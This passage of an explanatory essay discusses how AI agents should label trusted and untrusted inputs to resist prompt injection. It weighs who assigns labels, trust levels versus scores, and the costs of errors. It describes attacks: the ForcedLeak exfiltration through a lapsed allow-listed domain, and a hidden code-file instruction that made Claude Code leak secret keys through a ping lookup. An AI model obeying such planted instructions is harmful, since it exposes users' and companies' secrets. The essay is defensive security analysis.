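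Noma reported the flaw on 28 July. Salesforce began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for its agents on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. It also took back the expired domain, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). The new list blocks unlisted addresses, but the attack used a domain that Salesforce had already listed. Recovering the domain was therefore at least as important as enforcing the list, which will stay safe only if someone keeps checking who controls each entry.

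Lists of trusted sources go stale, as did the list of destinations that ForcedLeak exploited. If a supplier closes and its domain lapses, the domain's next owner can send properly authenticated email from it. The person who reported a GitHub issue can edit it after a maintainer has approved it. Permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that in most agent products, each click on "always allow" expands the agent's permissions, and nothing reduces them when the job is over.

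For text, a fairly simple remedy is for the program to tie the approval to a fingerprint of the exact version, so that any edit cancels it. People, accounts and domains have no fixed version, so their approval needs an expiry date or a fresh check at each use. An expiry date is a guess, since a domain can change hands the day after a review. Cancelling an approval also doesn't remove the notes and summaries an agent made while it was in force. To find those, the program needs a record of what each one came from, like the one MemLineage keeps.

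### Who should assign the labels

None of the people and programs that could label an input has all the information needed.

| Who labels | Information available | Information usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The user | What the request was meant to cover, and which people the user deals with | Who else can write to a source |
| The tool's developer | Which fields outsiders can fill in | Which outsiders a particular company relies on |
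| The company's administrator | Staff, suppliers, domains and shared folders | What a user intends in a particular task |
| The server that supplies the data | The author, permissions and edit history of each item | How the agent will use the item |
| A language model | The meaning of the text, and patterns in earlier decisions | Anything that nobody has written down |

Wang and colleagues compared eight academic designs for labelling. CaMeL and Prompt Flow Integrity leave the labelling to end users, which assumes they can say which tools and agents they trust. FIDES needs someone fluent in information-flow control. Most commonly, a developer or administrator assigns the labels before the agent is in use.

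None of the agent products and security add-ons they surveyed let users assign labels. They argue that the effort of labelling can't fully explain this, because companies haven't adopted the easy designs either. They suspect that people readily judge whether an action is risky but don't naturally think of a data source as more or less trusted.

That is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. Companies may also have been put off because agents completed fewer tasks, or because few servers send labels. The survey leaves out labels that users never see, such as those inside Salesforce's platform. GitHub's later integrity filter avoids much of the conceptual difficulty because it relies on merges, tags and reactions, which maintainers used before agents existed.

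Developers know the tools better than users do, but their mistakes affect every user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes one such mistake in Claude Code. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran `ping` without asking. `ping` tests whether a machine is reachable, and it first looks up the machine's name. A hidden instruction in a code file made the agent put secret keys into that name, and the lookup carried them to the attacker's server. Few users would have spotted this, and the developers had classed the command as harmless.

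Using a model to assign labels would save a great deal of work, but the results so far are too inaccurate for it to do so alone. Wang and colleagues cite three systems that make related decisions:

- AgentBound derives a tool's permissions from its source code with 80.9 per cent accuracy.
- AutoPermissions predicts whether a user would approve a request with 85.1 per cent accuracy.
- AgentSpec's automatically written rules cover 71 per cent of the necessary restrictions, which leaves nearly 30 per cent out.

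These figures are good enough for a first draft of the labels that a person then corrects. Outsiders would find it hard to influence a model that drafts labels from a company's own records before the agent runs. If the model instead reads each new email to decide whether to trust it, an attacker can try to manipulate that decision through the email's text. Costa and colleagues mention relabelling a document as trusted once it has passed an injection detector, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees.

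It is probably most practical to divide the job. The developer records who can write to each field. The administrator decides which of those writers the company accepts for which actions, and whether to believe a server's labels about its own data. The user can make an exception for a single task, such as paying one bill. The program then works out everything else. This still leaves gaps, because an administrator may never hear that a team has started copying customers' emails into a shared folder.

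### Two levels, several levels or a score

Wang and colleagues recommend starting with two levels, trusted and untrusted, and adding finer ones as users gain experience. Two levels are easy to explain and check, but a colleague's forwarded email ends up in the same class as an anonymous web page, and a colleague's progress report in the same class as the company's payment policy.

Having more than two trust levels helps only if the policy sets different minimum levels for different actions. Any single action has one minimum, which a source either meets or doesn't, so for that action five levels work the same as two. GitHub's five levels let maintainers show unreviewed reports to the agent that sorts them and hide them from the agent that edits code.

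A single scale of trust levels also assumes that any two sources can be ranked. The semi-trusted class that Ouyang and Hou define for audited tools doesn't fit naturally on their numbered scale, because the output's origin is well established but the reliability of its content isn't. In Chinaei's order, a signed price from a supplier's system always ranks below what the user types, although the price is more likely to be correct. Some designs avoid this by recording several properties separately, such as what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust it. This is more accurate but gives administrators more to fill in.

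Numerical scores are the hardest to use safely, although they look even more precise. Suppose an assistant reads twenty emails, each with a 99 per cent chance of being harmless. A program that gives the whole context the score of its lowest-scoring email will report 99 per cent. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one email is hostile is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). Multiplying the scores would account for this, but the 99 per cent is itself doubtful because attackers don't send mail at random.

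A score also needs a cut-off, and one that looks safe in a simple test may not stay safe. In MemLineage's tests with fading influence scores, a cut-off of 0.30 seemed adequate for a single step, but a chain of five steps needed 0.10 or lower. Scores are better suited to deciding which items a person should review first, where a wrong score delays a review instead of triggering a payment.

### What each kind of mistake costs

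A label can be wrong by trusting a hostile item or by distrusting an honest one. Let p be the chance that an item is hostile, L the loss if the agent acts on a hostile item, and B the cost of blocking an honest one. Trusting the item is cheaper on average when

p × L < (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p < B / (B + L)

If a wrong payment loses £2,000 and a needless check costs £2 of someone's time, the agent should skip the check only when p is below about 0.1 per cent. If the agent is moving an email into a folder, and undoing a mistake costs £1, it can skip the check even when p is as high as two thirds. The agent may therefore trust the same email enough for one action but not for the other.

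The sum understates the danger of trusting too much, because p isn't fixed. Once attackers learn that a company trusts everything in its private repositories or from a certain domain, they will try to put their text there. The £2,000 is also the loss from only one payment, and attackers can exploit a mistake in a rule many times before anyone notices.

Distrusting too much also causes problems that are easy to miss. Many systems treat anything without a label as untrusted, and Wang and colleagues warn that this can silently block legitimate work. A summary that leaves out a client's report may look complete to the manager who receives it. GitHub's filter reduces this problem by logging each item it removes and showing counts for each tool and user, so maintainers can start with a strict setting and loosen it if the agent is missing something it needs.

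Without such a log, people who run into unexplained refusals are likely to add whole domains to the trusted list or turn off the checks. An overly strict setting can then protect the company less than a moderate one would have.
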